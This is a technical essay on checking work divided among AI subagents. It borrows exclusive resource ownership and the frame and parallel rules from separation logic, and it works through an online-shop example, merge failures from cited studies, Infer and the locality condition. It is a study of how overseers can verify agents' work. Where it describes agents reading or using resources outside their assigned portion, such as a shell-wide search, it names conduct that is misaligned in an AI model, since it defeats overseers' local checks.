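# Exclusive resource ownership as a basis for checking multi-agent task decompositions

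## Dividing a task among AI agents and checking the parts

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal by calling tools to read files, run commands, query databases and write changes. Many systems now split one large task among several agents. An *orchestrator*, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Each *subagent* carries out one part. An *overseer*, which may be a person, a program or another model, must then decide whether the combined work is acceptable. This is difficult because two pieces of work can each be correct alone but produce a wrong result when combined. Computer scientists faced the same problem decades ago in programs whose parts run at the same time. One solution they developed is exclusive ownership, which lets a verifier check each part separately if each part accesses only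 the resources it owns.

### How agents divide and merge work

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang et al., 2026) gives two reasons for splitting a task. A single agent is slow because it produces its output one step at a time, and its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) limits the size of the job. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, adds that test logs and exploration notes bury the useful information in a long conversation and make the model less reliable. The main agent in Codex therefore keeps the requirements and decisions, while subagents do the work that generates logs and notes, then send back summaries. Willison (2026), who writes about AI coding tools, described this pattern in March as widely supported.

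Codex usually divides a task when the user requests parallel work or the project's instructions specify it. On the Ultra setting, OpenAI also lets the model delegate without being asked. Codex then starts the subagents and collects their results in one response. The guide recommends stating in the request how to divide the work, whether to wait for every subagent, and what each should return. It also advises more care when several agents write code at once than when they only read.

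Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can divide work among agents in several ways, which Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* compares. In the simplest, the main agent hands a side task to a subagent, which works in its own context window and returns a summary. For larger jobs, a script can hold the plan, run many subagents and check their findings against each other. Claude Code also has agent teams, which were still experimental and off by default in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a lead agent puts tasks on a shared list, teammates claim them and message each other directly, and the lead combines their findings. A file lock keeps two teammates from claiming the same task at the same time. Nothing comparable keeps them from editing the same source file, so Anthropic advises users to give each teammate its own set of files.

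Other arrangements give each agent a private copy of the code. Claude Code's `/batch` command splits one large change among 5 to 30 subagents, each of which works in a separate checkout of the repository and proposes its result as a pull request. Git, the standard version-control program, then merges the copies by comparing their text. It reports a conflict when two agents have edited the same lines in different ways, but it cannot detect when edits in different places contradict each other. Some resources do not allow private copies. Lyu and colleagues give the examples of production databases and running server clusters, where an agent's changes take effect immediately.

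### Parts that pass alone and fail together

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives a small example of the overseer's problem. A service reads prices from a database. One agent adds a cache that keeps recently read prices in memory, and changes the existing update function to delete the cached copy of any price it updates. Another agent, working from the original code, adds a function that updates many prices at once and writes directly to the database. Each change is correct on its own, and git merges them without a conflict. But when a bulk update in the merged service lowers a price from 100 to 80 in the database, a query still returns the cached price of 100.

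To reproduce this kind of failure on real code, Xia and colleagues built 36 tasks around 12 helper functions from Django, a web framework. A script changed how a helper had to be called while an agent, unaware of the change, wrote new code that called it. In 105 of 108 runs, the agent's code passed alone and merged cleanly but failed when combined with the script's change. On 417 pairs of real changes that Django's maintainers had already accepted, only 1 of 834 runs failed in this way. Neither figure gives the rate for new, unreviewed parallel work, because the 36 tasks were designed to cause the failure and review had probably removed most clashes from the accepted changes.

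*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of requests chosen to interact. In "contradictory" pairs, both requests need changes to the same code, and a programmer who knows of both can satisfy both, but merging two separate solutions fails. One agent (Claude Opus 4.8) given both requests solved 62% of these pairs, while two agents working in parallel, each unaware of the other, solved 16%. Across all the parallel set-ups, in 58% of the failures on contradictory pairs, each agent's half passed its own tests but no way of merging the halves passed the joint tests. Almost all of these failures produced a merge conflict, which would have warned an overseer. Failures were harder to notice on "complementary" pairs, in which the two halves had to share an interface. In 53% of the failures on these pairs, the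 halves merged without a conflict but then broke because they used different names, function arguments or data shapes.

Those agents worked for different users and had no orchestrator. Mediratta and colleagues also tried a version in which one agent received both requests and delegated each to a subagent. Success on the contradictory pairs was 58%, close to the single agent's 62%. Across six configurations with open-weight models, the orchestrated version averaged 46%, compared with 60% for a single agent and 19% for unaware parallel agents. An orchestrator that knows the whole task evidently prevents many of these failures, but the overseer still receives a wrong result in a large share of cases.

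The same thing happens outside code. Lyu and colleagues ran two agents on a live server cluster. One had to find and repair every service running a faulty software image. The other had to prepare a trial release of one service by copying the image that the service was using. The second agent copied the image before the first repaired the service, and the first missed the copy because it had listed the faulty services before the copy existed. Both agents reported success, but the cluster now had a trial release built on the faulty image, ready to receive customers' traffic.

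An overseer can respond by checking the combined result. *CooperBench* (2026), a benchmark for cooperating coding agents, merges two agents' patches and runs both sets of tests on the merged code. This global check is useful, but it catches only the interactions that the tests exercise. To reason about the rest, an overseer has to consider the parts in combination. Thirty subagents, the most that `/batch` starts, form 435 pairs. Checking pairs is not enough, because Xia and colleagues point out that three or more changes may fail together even when every pair works, and thirty subagents form 4,060 groups of three.

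### Specifications and Hoare triples

Checking a part alone requires a statement of what that part must do. Program verification has a standard form for such a statement, which Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced and which now carries his name. A *Hoare triple* is written

{P} C {Q}

where C is a program, P is the *precondition* and Q is the *postcondition*. It means: if P is true when C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true at the end. (Hoare's own notation was P{Q}R, with the program in the middle.) For instance,

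{x = 3} x := x + 1 {x = 4}

is a true triple: whenever x is 3 and the program adds one to it, x is 4 afterwards. If x is 5 at the start, the triple gives no information about the result. The same goes for a program that never finishes, a proviso that Hoare spelled out. A subagent that exhausts its token budget halfway through has therefore not violated its triple, although it has not done its job either.

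A *specification* here consists of a precondition that a part may assume and a postcondition that it must establish. Hoare saw a practical benefit in writing specifications down: a programmer can replace any subroutine with another that meets the same specification, and the proof of the larger program remains valid.

Hoare's paper left out parallel execution and named pointers as a real difficulty. A pointer is a variable that holds the address of a storage cell. Two pointers may hold the same address, so a change made through one silently alters what a programmer finds through the other. O'Hearn (2019), in *Separation Logic*, recounts how he, John Reynolds and others dealt with this by extending Hoare's system. In separation logic, P describes only a portion of the state, and {P} C {Q} also limits which storage C may use. Given a portion in which P is true, C will never try to use storage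 outside it, except for storage newly allocated during the run. If C finishes, it leaves a portion in which Q is true.

### The online shop

An invented online shop illustrates the remaining terms. In its repository, code in the `pricing/` directory computes what customers pay, and code in the `shipping/` directory computes delivery quotes. Both use the same config file, which holds the currency and the minimum order value for free shipping, 50 euros. Their tests also run against the same database of sample products and orders.

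The shop's owner wants two changes. Agent P will change how prices are rounded, and agent S will change how shipping quotes are computed. (The P stands for pricing and has nothing to do with the precondition P.) The orchestrator gives each a specification of one line:

- Agent P: {every list price is a whole number of cents} *change the rounding* {every price charged is the list price rounded to the nearest 5 cents}
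- Agent S: {the config file gives the free-shipping threshold in euros} *change the quotes* {orders at or above the threshold ship free, and all others pay the carrier's rate for their weight}

| Term | Meaning | In the shop |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Resource | Anything an agent can read, change or use up | A file in `pricing/`, a row in the test database, a token budget |
| Footprint | All the resources that a piece of work reads or changes | For agent S: `shipping/`, the config file and the sample orders in its tests |
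| Frame | The part of the state outside a footprint, which the work must leave unchanged | For agent S: `pricing/`, among other things |
| Ownership | The exclusive right, at a given time, to use a resource | Only agent P may use `pricing/` until its change is merged |
| Interference | A change by one agent that invalidates something another agent's work relies on | Agent P rewrites the threshold in cents while agent S's code expects euros |
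| Local check | A check of one agent's work against its own specification, without examining the other agents | Comparing agent S's change, and its test results, with agent S's line above |

An agent's footprint includes what it reads as well as what it edits. Agent S doesn't need to edit the config file, but its quotes depend on the free-shipping threshold in that file. Suppose agent P converts all amounts in the file to cents, changing the threshold from 50 to 5,000. Agent S's new code, written and tested against the old file, would read 5,000 as euros, and almost nobody would get free shipping. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) tested a similar case, in which one agent changed an invoice field from dollars to cents while another wrote code to total the invoices from the old field. With Claude Opus 4.8 and no coordination, the two changes merged cleanly but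 the total was wrong in all 15 runs.

An agent can touch another agent's footprint without interfering. If agent P only corrected a spelling mistake in a comment in the config file, agent S's precondition would still hold. "Interference" has the same sense in work on concurrent programs. *Resources, Concurrency, and Local Reasoning* (O'Hearn, 2004) describes an aim, dating to the 1970s, of reasoning about one process by itself, with an assurance that no other process can invalidate the reasoning by tampering with its state.

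The phrase "at a given time" in the definition of ownership also comes from practice with programs. One process may fill a piece of storage and pass it to another, along with the right to use it. O'Hearn reports that this example led him and his colleagues to read an assertion about a storage cell as "I own x", from the point of view of one process. In the shop, agent P could own the config file in the morning and agent S could own it in the afternoon.

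### The proposal

Suppose the orchestrator gives each subagent its own set of resources, no two sets overlap, and each subagent uses only its own set. No subagent could then change anything that another's work relies on. The overseer could check agent P's work and agent S's work separately, each against its own specification, and then combine the results without checking how the changes interact. For thirty subagents, disjoint ownership might therefore replace a search through thousands of combinations with thirty local checks.

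For programs, separation logic's frame rule and parallel rule permit this step, and both have been proved sound. Applying the step to AI agents is an inference by analogy, and little published work attempts it. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) sketches a version in which the certificate for each agent action mentions only the resources that the action reads and writes, and frame rules fit the certificate into a larger context. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) defines an agent as a function that receives only the part of the state within its role's footprint and has no channel for messages from other agents.

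## The separation logic rules that let separate proofs be combined

### Checking every step against every assertion

Before separation logic, a verifier who wanted to combine proofs of parallel processes usually had to check the proofs against each other. In the method of Owicki and Gries (1976), in *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I*, the verifier first proves each process correct as if it ran alone. The written proof has an assertion before every step, which must be true when that step begins, and one more assertion at the end. The verifier then shows that no step of one process can make an assertion in another process's proof false. For a step T in one process and an assertion A in another's proof, this means proving

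{A ∧ pre(T)} T {A}

where pre(T) is the assertion before T and ∧ is the ordinary "and". If A is true when T is about to run, A must still be true afterwards.

Owicki and Gries give a tiny example. A variable x starts at 0. One process adds 1 to it and the other adds 2, each in a single indivisible step. Alone, the first process could rely on x = 0. In parallel it can't, because the other process may already have added 2. So the verifier weakens the assertions until they survive:

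- {x = 0 or x = 2} x := x + 1 {x = 1 or x = 3}
- {x = 0 or x = 1} x := x + 2 {x = 2 or x = 3}

Each process has one step and two assertions, which makes four checks. One check is whether adding 2 can falsify "x = 0 or x = 2". The step's precondition allows only 0 or 1, so x must be 0 if both conditions hold. Adding 2 then gives x = 2, and the assertion is still true. The other three checks also succeed. When both processes finish, both postconditions are true, and only x = 3 satisfies both.

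Suppose five agents each have 10 steps and a proof with 11 assertions. There are 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs of agents. The order matters because checking P's steps against S's proof is separate from checking S's steps against P's. Each pair needs 10 × 11 = 110 checks, so the total is 20 × 110 = 2,200. Thirty agents of the same size would need 95,700 checks.

Checking 2,200 cases is still much better than tracing the possible orders of execution, since five processes of ten steps can interleave in about 5 × 10³¹ ways. Owicki and Gries warn that testing will rarely uncover every mistake, because the order that causes a failure may never come up. They call their check "quite mechanical", and many of the cases would be trivial because the step changes nothing that the assertion mentions. But an overseer can't check one agent's work in isolation. Whoever checks agent P's steps needs the other four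 proofs, and changing one of those steps means rechecking it against all four. The overseer would also need a record of what each agent relied on at each step, which agents don't normally supply.

### The separating conjunction

Separation logic avoids these checks by tracking which part of memory each assertion describes. The assertion x ↦ v, read "x points to v", describes a portion of memory with exactly one cell, whose address is x and whose content is v. Suppose a memory has two cells, at addresses 10 and 42, and both contain the number 3. If x is 10 and y is 42, this statement is true of the memory:

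x ↦ 3 * y ↦ 3

The *separating conjunction* P * Q is true of a portion of the state if that portion can be split into two parts that share no cells, with P true of the first and Q true of the second. Here cell 10 goes into the first part and cell 42 into the second.

Now let x and y both be 10. The ordinary conjunction x ↦ 3 ∧ y ↦ 3 is true of cell 10 by itself, because it describes the same cell twice. But x ↦ 3 * y ↦ 3 is false, because one cell cannot go into both parts. For the same reason, x ↦ v * x ↦ v is false for every x, v and memory. The tutorial slides *Concurrent Separation Logic* (O'Hearn, 2009) label this case "trying to be two places at once". If x ↦ v means "I own cell x", no two processes can own the same cell.

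The difference also matters for resources that an agent uses up, such as tokens. If "and" is the ordinary conjunction, "there are 1,000 tokens and there are 1,000 tokens" is true with only 1,000 tokens, whereas the separating conjunction requires 2,000.

### What a triple forbids

Because a triple in separation logic also limits which storage the program may use, it can be false even when its postcondition holds. Let [x] := 4 be the program that writes 4 into the cell at address x, and let x and y be different addresses. Consider

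{y ↦ 3} [x] := 4 {y ↦ 3}

This triple is false even though the write leaves y's cell alone, because the precondition covers only y's cell and the program writes to another one. O'Hearn's slides give a starker case, {true} [x] := 7 {??}, where no postcondition makes the triple true, because "true" does not guarantee the program any cell to write to. A program that only reads x's cell also needs that cell in its precondition.

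*Concurrent Separation Logic* (Brookes and O'Hearn, 2016), a retrospective on the method, calls its underlying principle the *Ownership Hypothesis*: a piece of code can access only the state that it owns. The paper also describes a *Separation Property*, by which the state at any moment divides into the portions that processes own and the portions that locks protect. *Concurrency & Local Reasoning*, a set of notes from the research institute MPI-SWS, describes ownership as both a promise that a process will stay inside its portion and an assumption that no other process will enter it.

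According to the same notes, ownership appears only in the proof. The running program contains no table of owners and needs none, because a program that uses resources it doesn't own has no valid proof. Nobody writes such a proof for an AI agent, so an overseer has to confirm in some other way that the agent used only the resources assigned to it.

### The frame rule and the parallel rule

The *frame rule* extends a proof about a small portion of the state to a larger one:

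from {P} C {Q}, infer {P * R} C {Q * R}

R can be any statement about the rest of the state. From {x ↦ 3} [x] := 4 {x ↦ 4}, for example, the rule gives

{x ↦ 3 * y ↦ 3} [x] := 4 {x ↦ 4 * y ↦ 3}

The step would be wrong with ∧ in place of *, because x and y could then be the same address and the write would change both.

The frame rule is named after the frame problem in artificial intelligence, which is how to describe a change without listing everything that stays the same. *Separation Logic* illustrates the rule's benefit with a procedure that deletes a binary tree. The procedure calls itself on the left subtree, then on the right subtree, and then deletes the root. Its specification mentions only the tree it receives. The frame rule guarantees that the first call leaves the right subtree and the root intact. Without the rule, the programmer would also have to specify what the procedure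 leaves unchanged.

The *parallel rule* combines two proofs:

from {P1} C1 {Q1} and {P2} C2 {Q2}, infer {P1 * P2} C1 ‖ C2 {Q1 * Q2}

Here C1 ‖ C2 means that the two programs run at the same time. If one process changes x's cell from 3 to 4 while another changes y's cell from 3 to 5, the rule gives

{x ↦ 3 * y ↦ 3} [x] := 4 ‖ [y] := 5 {x ↦ 4 * y ↦ 5}

and nobody has to compare one process's steps with the other's proof. Brookes and O'Hearn state the rule for any number of processes.

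They also point out that the rule is unsound if ∧ replaces ∗. Suppose one process writes 4 into x's cell while the other does nothing, and both start from x ↦ 3. The first ends with x ↦ 4, and the second, judged alone, ends with x ↦ 3. The rule with ∧ would then conclude that the cell contains both 4 and 3.

The original parallel rule has a side condition that neither process may change a variable that appears in the other's program, precondition or postcondition. This is needed because * divides memory cells but not the variables that hold their addresses. If the second process set x to 42, the assertion x ↦ 4 would refer to a different cell, even though nobody had touched the old one. The frame rule needs a similar condition, that C changes no variable in R. Brookes and O'Hearn describe the treatment of variables as a historical choice of presentation, and in some later versions * covers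 variables too. Those versions seem a better model for agents. If a specification refers to "the files on the release branch", the branch name is also a resource that somebody must own.

Both rules are sound because ordinary program commands satisfy a locality condition, and whether an AI agent satisfies it is a separate question.

### The online shop, line by line

The parallel rule does not yet apply to agents P and S, because the code in both `pricing/` and `shipping/` reads the config file. Suppose the orchestrator gives the config file to agent S. Agent P gets a private copy of the currency setting, and its tests use that copy. Agent P also gets the sample products, and agent S gets the sample orders, whose totals are already in the database, so its tests run no pricing code. Each precondition and postcondition now has to include ownership as well as the facts from the one-line specifications:

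- *cents*: I own `pricing/`, the sample products and the private currency setting, and every list price is a whole number of cents.
- *rounded*: I own the same resources, and every price charged is the list price rounded to the nearest 5 cents.
- *euros*: I own `shipping/`, the config file and the sample orders, and the config file gives the free-shipping threshold in euros.
- *quoted*: I own the same resources, orders at or above the threshold ship free, and all others pay the carrier's rate for their weight.
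- *rest*: every other file and database row is as it was at the start.

The combined result then follows in six lines.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | {cents} change the rounding {rounded} | Local check of agent P |
| 2 | {euros} change the quotes {quoted} | Local check of agent S |
| 3 | {cents * euros} change the rounding ‖ change the quotes {rounded * quoted} | Parallel rule, from lines 1 and 2 |
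| 4 | {cents * euros * rest} change the rounding ‖ change the quotes {rounded * quoted * rest} | Frame rule, from line 3 |
| 5 | cents * euros * rest is true at the start | The two agents' lists share no resource, and each statement is true of its own part |
| 6 | If both agents finish, rounded * quoted * rest is true | Lines 4 and 5 |

Lines 3 and 4 hold for agents only by analogy. Lines 1 and 2 are also weaker than in a program proof, because reading a change and running its tests gives an overseer evidence that the triple holds but does not prove it.

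If agent P converts the config file to cents, line 1 is false, because the config file is not among the resources in *cents*. The earlier explanation of this mistake needed both agents' code, but here the overseer can detect the mistake from the list of files that agent P changed, without opening anything agent S wrote. An unauthorized read also makes line 1 false, but it does not show up in the list of changed files.

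Line 6 gives the overseer two postconditions, but together they may not ensure what the shop's owner wanted. For example, an item listed at 49.98 euros now costs 50.00, and neither postcondition specifies whether it ships free.

### Fifteen checks in place of 2,200

With five agents, the parallel rule requires five local proofs and 10 checks that each pair of portions of the state is disjoint. The Owicki-Gries method also requires five local proofs, but it needs 2,200 interference checks instead of the 10 disjointness checks. With thirty agents, the parallel rule needs 435 disjointness checks, compared with 95,700 interference checks for Owicki-Gries.

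The disjointness checks are also easier. Each only tests whether two lists share an entry, and a program that records an owner for every resource can do them all in one pass by rejecting any second claim. Checking pairs is enough because, if no resource is on two lists, the state splits into all thirty portions at once. With merged changes, three can fail together even though every pair works.

This saving limits what the parallel rule can prove. It cannot handle the example with x := x + 1 and x := x + 2, because both processes need x and only one can own it. O'Hearn acknowledged in 2004 that methods that tolerate interference are much more powerful than Hoare's early rules based on separation, but also much less modular. Separation logic recovers some of that power by putting shared state behind a lock with a lock invariant. The simple rule still does not cover two agents that must edit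 the same function at the same time.

Whether two tasks conflict also depends on how finely the owner divides a resource. Parallel mergesort sorts the left and right halves of an array at the same time and then merges them. Hoare's 1972 parallel rule, which used ∧ and restrictions on variables, could not handle this program because it treated a change to one element as a change to the whole array. With *, each process owns half the array and the proof is almost trivial. *Separation Logic* recounts that Hoare exclaimed "We can prove parallel quicksort!" when he saw the new rule. By the same reasoning, two agents that work on different functions in one file conflict if each must own the whole file, but may not if each can own just its function.

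Separation removes the work of comparing proofs, but somebody still has to prove each part correct, and that takes a lot of work. *Separation Logic* reports that one team needed 216,000 lines of proof to verify 1,300 lines of a commercial operating-system kernel.

### How the rules were proved sound

John Reynolds was the first to describe a program logic with the separating conjunction, building on Rod Burstall's ideas. Samin Ishtiaq and Peter O'Hearn independently arrived at the same logic, and O'Hearn, Reynolds and Hongseok Yang then developed it into a mature system for sequential programs. O'Hearn extended it to parallel programs in a note he circulated around 2002.

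O'Hearn tried for months to prove the extended rules sound but, as Brookes and O'Hearn recall, "got nowhere near a formal soundness theorem". The difficulty was ownership transfer, in which one process hands a cell to another while both are running. Reynolds then found that the rule for locks, combined with a standard rule of Hoare logic, could prove false statements if lock invariants were unrestricted. O'Hearn asked Stephen Brookes, a specialist in the mathematics of concurrent programs, for help. In 2004 Brookes proved the rules sound for *precise* lock invariants, which identify exactly which cells the lock protects. Brookes and O'Hearn shared the 2016 Gödel Prize for this work.

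The episode is a reason to be cautious about applying the rules to agents informally. O'Hearn had good principles that seemed to justify the logic, but the unrestricted version still allowed false conclusions.

The frame rule also failed later, when the goal changed from proving that bugs are absent, as Hoare logic does, to proving that a bug is present. Le, Raad and colleagues built the analyser Pulse-X on incorrectness logic, which has this second goal. According to the slides of *Incorrectness Logic for Scalable Bug Detection*, the frame rule is unsound in this setting under the standard model of memory. It became sound again only when the researchers adopted a model that keeps a record of every memory cell, even after the program frees it.

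### Infer and the review of one change at a time

The closest industrial precedent for reviewing agents' work part by part is Infer, a program that looks for bugs in source code without running it. It began in 2008, when Cristiano Calcagno asked what kept separation logic tools from handling millions of lines of code. O'Hearn answered that people had to write the preconditions. Calcagno and O'Hearn then worked with Dino Distefano and Yang to find a way to compute the preconditions. Calcagno, Distefano and O'Hearn founded a company to develop the tool, and Facebook bought the company in 2013.

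The technique is called *bi-abduction*. Infer's *Separation logic and bi-abduction* explains it with an example function that closes two resources, r1 and r2. The analysis starts by assuming that the function owns nothing.

1. The first call closes r1, which requires r1 to be open. Infer adds "r1 is open" to the function's precondition. After the call, r1 is closed.
2. The second call closes r2, which requires r2 to be open. Infer adds that to the precondition too. The call doesn't involve r1, so by the frame rule r1 stays closed.
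3. The result is a complete specification: {r1 is open * r2 is open} before, {r1 is closed * r2 is closed} after.

Infer compares the state before a call with what the call requires. It adds whatever is missing to the caller's precondition and treats whatever is left over as the frame. This lets it find a procedure's footprint without anyone declaring it.

Because each procedure gets its own specification, Infer can analyse a procedure without knowing what calls it. When a programmer changes some code, Infer re-analyses the change and reuses its results for the rest. At Facebook, programmers submitted thousands of changes a day to a codebase of millions of lines, and Infer commented on each change during code review. *Separation Logic* calls checking single changes even more important than handling large programs, since re-analysing the whole codebase for every change would usually be too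 slow. An overseer who receives changes from thirty subagents has a similar need to check each change without re-analysing everything.

Infer is still in use. According to the Infer Practitioners Workshop (2023), it was then analysing thousands of code changes a month inside Meta, Facebook's parent company, and programmers fixed thousands of bugs before the code was merged. The POPL talk *An LLVM frontend for Infer for Swift analysis* (January 2026) described work to extend it to the Swift code in Meta's iPhone apps. CodeRabbit, a commercial code-review service, runs Infer on changed files.

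Infer has since replaced its original bi-abduction checker with a newer one called Pulse, according to the release notes for version 1.3.0 (2026). The design is still compositional and still uses separation logic, according to the abstract of the VMCAI keynote *Current State of the Industrial-Strength Infer Static Analysis Platform* (2026). But Pulse looks for bugs and does not try to prove that there are none. Infer's *Pulse* explains that the checker reports an error only when the error occurs regardless of the function's input. The checker also makes optimistic assumptions about functions whose code it cannot find, so it misses some real bugs.

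A clean report is therefore weaker evidence than a proof, and sometimes very weak evidence. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) ran several versions of Infer on C and C++ code with known vulnerabilities. Version 1.3 failed to build the code in 108 cases, mostly because parts of the source were missing. Even a successful run did not show that Infer had analysed the vulnerable code. An overseer who relies on local checks has to confirm that each check covered the part it was supposed to cover.

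Infer also checks for a narrower range of mistakes than an overseer cares about. It looks mainly for faults that would be errors in almost any program, such as null pointers and memory leaks. It can't detect that a program fails to round prices to 5 cents as the shop's owner wanted. Its record shows that reviewing changes locally can work at industrial scale for general faults, but it isn't evidence that the same approach can check whether an agent did what somebody asked.

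## The locality condition and whether an AI agent meets it

Brookes proved the rules of concurrent separation logic sound for one model of memory and the commands that act on it. In *Local Action and Abstract Separation Logic* (2007), Calcagno, O'Hearn and Yang showed that the frame rule and the parallel rule hold for any primitive commands, acting on any resource that can be divided into portions, provided that every command is *local*. A command is local if state outside its footprint neither affects what the command can do nor changes when it runs. Whether the rules could also apply to AI agents depends on whether an agent's actions meet this condition.

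### Separation algebras

The general proof needs only a few facts about how state divides. A *separation algebra* is a set of portions of state with an operation, written •, that joins two separate portions into a larger one. It has four properties:

- Some portions cannot join. Two sets of files can't if both contain a file at `shipping/rates.py`, just as two portions of memory can't if both contain cell 10.
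- The order and grouping of the portions make no difference.
- Joining the empty portion to another one changes nothing.
- The whole and one part together determine the other part.

Memory cells and files fit this description. *Footprints in Local Reasoning* (Raza and Gardner, 2009) also lists the natural numbers under addition, which would suit a token budget, where 600 • 400 = 1,000. The separating conjunction P * Q works as before, with • joining the two parts.

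### The condition, and a command that fails it

Calcagno and colleagues treat a command as a function f. Given a starting portion σ, f(σ) is the set of all final portions that the command might produce. If the command might try to use something that σ doesn't contain, f(σ) is a *fault* instead. The frame rule is sound for a command exactly when the command has two properties:

- *Safety monotonicity*: if the command does not fault on a portion, it does not fault on any larger portion that includes it.
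- *Frame property*: if the command does not fault on σ1, then every outcome on σ1 • σ2 is an outcome it could have produced on σ1 alone, joined to an unchanged σ2.

One condition covers both. For all separate portions σ1 and σ2,

f(σ1 • σ2) ⊑ f(σ1) * {σ2}

The left side is the set of outcomes when σ2 is also present. The right side takes each outcome on σ1 alone and joins σ2 to it. The symbol ⊑ means that the right side includes everything on the left, and a fault counts as including everything. The condition therefore holds automatically if the command faults on σ1 alone, which means that σ1 was too small for the command.

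Calcagno and colleagues give an example of a command that is not local: set every allocated cell to 0. Start with a single cell, at address 10, that contains 2. The only outcome is 10 ↦ 0. Now add a second cell, at address 42, that also contains 2. Locality allows just one outcome, in which cell 10 contains 0 and cell 42 still contains 2. But the command sets both to 0. The frame rule would turn a true triple into a false one:

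- True: {10 ↦ 2} set all cells to 0 {10 ↦ 0}
- False: {10 ↦ 2 * 42 ↦ 2} set all cells to 0 {10 ↦ 0 * 42 ↦ 2}

The languages that researchers study with separation logic have no such command, and a programmer typically can't write one in C or Java either, but it takes only one line in a shell. A search-and-replace over every file below the current directory has the same defect, because its effect grows as files are added there.

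A command can also fail the condition without changing anything outside its footprint. Suppose a command counts the allocated cells and writes the total into cell 10. It writes 1 if only cell 10 is allocated, and 2 if cell 42 is allocated as well. In the second case cell 42 is unchanged, but the outcome was impossible on cell 10 alone. The frame property therefore restricts the information a command can use as well as the cells it can change.

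Whether a command is local also depends on how the state is divided. Raza and Gardner point out that when • is addition, adding a constant is local but multiplying by a constant generally is not. Using 100 tokens from a budget is local because it leaves 500 of 600 tokens and, with 400 more at the start, 900 of 1,000. Using half the remaining tokens is not local. It leaves 300 of 600, so with 400 more at the start it should leave 700, but it leaves 500. Similarly, a tool that reformats a whole file is local if agents own whole files, but not if two agents own different functions in the same file.

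### Why local steps are enough for parallel work

Suppose two processes start from σP • σS, and the first process takes a step. By the locality condition, the result is something that step could have produced on σP alone, with σS unchanged. When the second process runs, σS is therefore still exactly as that process's proof assumes. The same argument applies to every later step, in whatever order the steps run. This is the core of the proof by Calcagno and colleagues, which requires only that the primitive commands be local.

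*An Operational Semantics for Concurrent Separation Logic* (Soares, Ravara and Melo de Sousa, 2014) reports that Wehrman and Berdine found a counterexample to the original soundness proof. The logic was then extended to record explicitly the variables that each specification relies on.

A program built from local commands is also local if it runs them in sequence, chooses between them, or repeats one in a loop. An "if" must also not branch on a condition whose result extra state could change. In the language that Calcagno and colleagues define, a program faults if it tests a condition that the state it owns doesn't determine. For example, it may test whether a cell it owns contains 3, but not whether anyone has allocated cell 42.

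### An agent with a shell

These results are about programs, and applying them to AI agents is still an inference. The machine-checked proof in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, for instance, covers ordinary Hoare-style reasoning about an agent's actions but not the separation-logic version.

A coding agent works in a loop. The model generates a tool call from the transcript so far, and the tool's output is added to the transcript. If nobody else can write to the transcript, it is part of the agent's portion of the state. The model's output depends only on the transcript and random sampling. So if every tool call were local, the whole run would be local too, for the same reason that a loop of local commands is.

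Many tool calls are not local. In the online shop, suppose agent S needs to round a delivery quote and searches the whole repository for an existing rounding function. If the repository contained only agent S's own portion, which includes `shipping/`, agent S would find nothing and write its own function. Because `pricing/` is also present, agent S finds agent P's half-finished function and imports it. Agent S has changed no file outside `shipping/`, but this still violates the frame property because it has produced code that it would not have written from its own portion alone.

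Agents read far more than they change. *SWE-sweep* (2026) asked agents to find and fix bugs in 100 repositories. The median run read between 2.6% and 6.9% of a repository's files. Opus read an average of 159 different files per repository, and Terra read 49. In one small repository, testify, Opus read 45 of the 55 files. An open-ended search for bugs encourages wide reading, so agents with narrower tasks may read less. But such counts omit some of what agents see. *RepoMirage* (2026), for example, does not count a file as accessed if the agent only saw its name in a directory listing, although the name can influence a plan.

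What agents see also influences what they do next. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied 499 runs in which an agent had to find the files relevant to a reported issue. The file paths that had just appeared in tool output were the best predictor of the agent's next action, while the dependencies between files in the code were less informative.

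A direct test of the frame property would add a file, leave everything else the same and compare the results. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) came close by giving four coding agents the same tasks with and without a context file, which describes a repository and gives instructions for working in it. With a model-written file, agents took on average 2.5 more steps on one benchmark and 3.9 more on another, and costs rose by 20% and 23% respectively. Agents generally followed the file's instructions, but their success rate did not change significantly. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) likewise found that such a file could alter an agent's behaviour but never turned a near-miss into a pass.

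This evidence is limited because agent software gives context files to the model automatically, and an ordinary file probably has less influence. A stable success rate also doesn't show that the frame property holds, because two solutions may both pass the tests while only one imports a function that another agent is about to rename.

### Random output

Two runs of the same agent on the same task usually produce different code. This does not violate locality, because f(σ) is a set that can contain every possible outcome. A postcondition only has to hold for each outcome in the set.

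Extra state may even remove some outcomes. Raza and Gardner describe a program that allocates a cell, records its address in x and frees the cell. With no other cells present, x can end up holding any address. If somebody else already owns cell 1, x can hold any address except 1. The program is still local, because anything true of every original outcome is also true of those that remain. *A Case for Behavior-Preserving Actions in Separation Logic* (Costanzo and Shao, 2012) contrasts this standard definition with the more obvious one, under which extra state would not affect a program's behaviour.

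The condition also allows the set of outcomes to become empty, which represents a program that never finishes. Like a Hoare triple, the condition therefore covers only runs that finish.

The locality condition considers only which outcomes are possible, but an overseer who relies on success rates also needs to know how likely they are. Suppose agent S, tested alone, produces correct quotes in 95 runs out of 100. An extra file could lower that to 60 without making any new outcome possible. The condition would still hold, but the measured reliability would be wrong for the full repository. Raza and Gardner define a stricter property, *determinism constancy*, which replaces ⊑ with = so that extra state can't remove outcomes. This property still compares only possible outcomes, so the overseer could carry a success rate from an isolated test to the full repository only if the probabilities also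 stayed the same.

A language model also assigns some small probability to almost any output, so hardly any useful postcondition holds for every possible run. In practice, the overseer has to check the result the agent actually produced.

### Names for new files

Programs can create new memory cells without interfering with each other. In separation logic, the command that allocates a cell may return any unused address, and its specification does not guarantee a particular one. If cell 42 is already in use, the command cannot return 42 but can still return any other unused address, so it is local.

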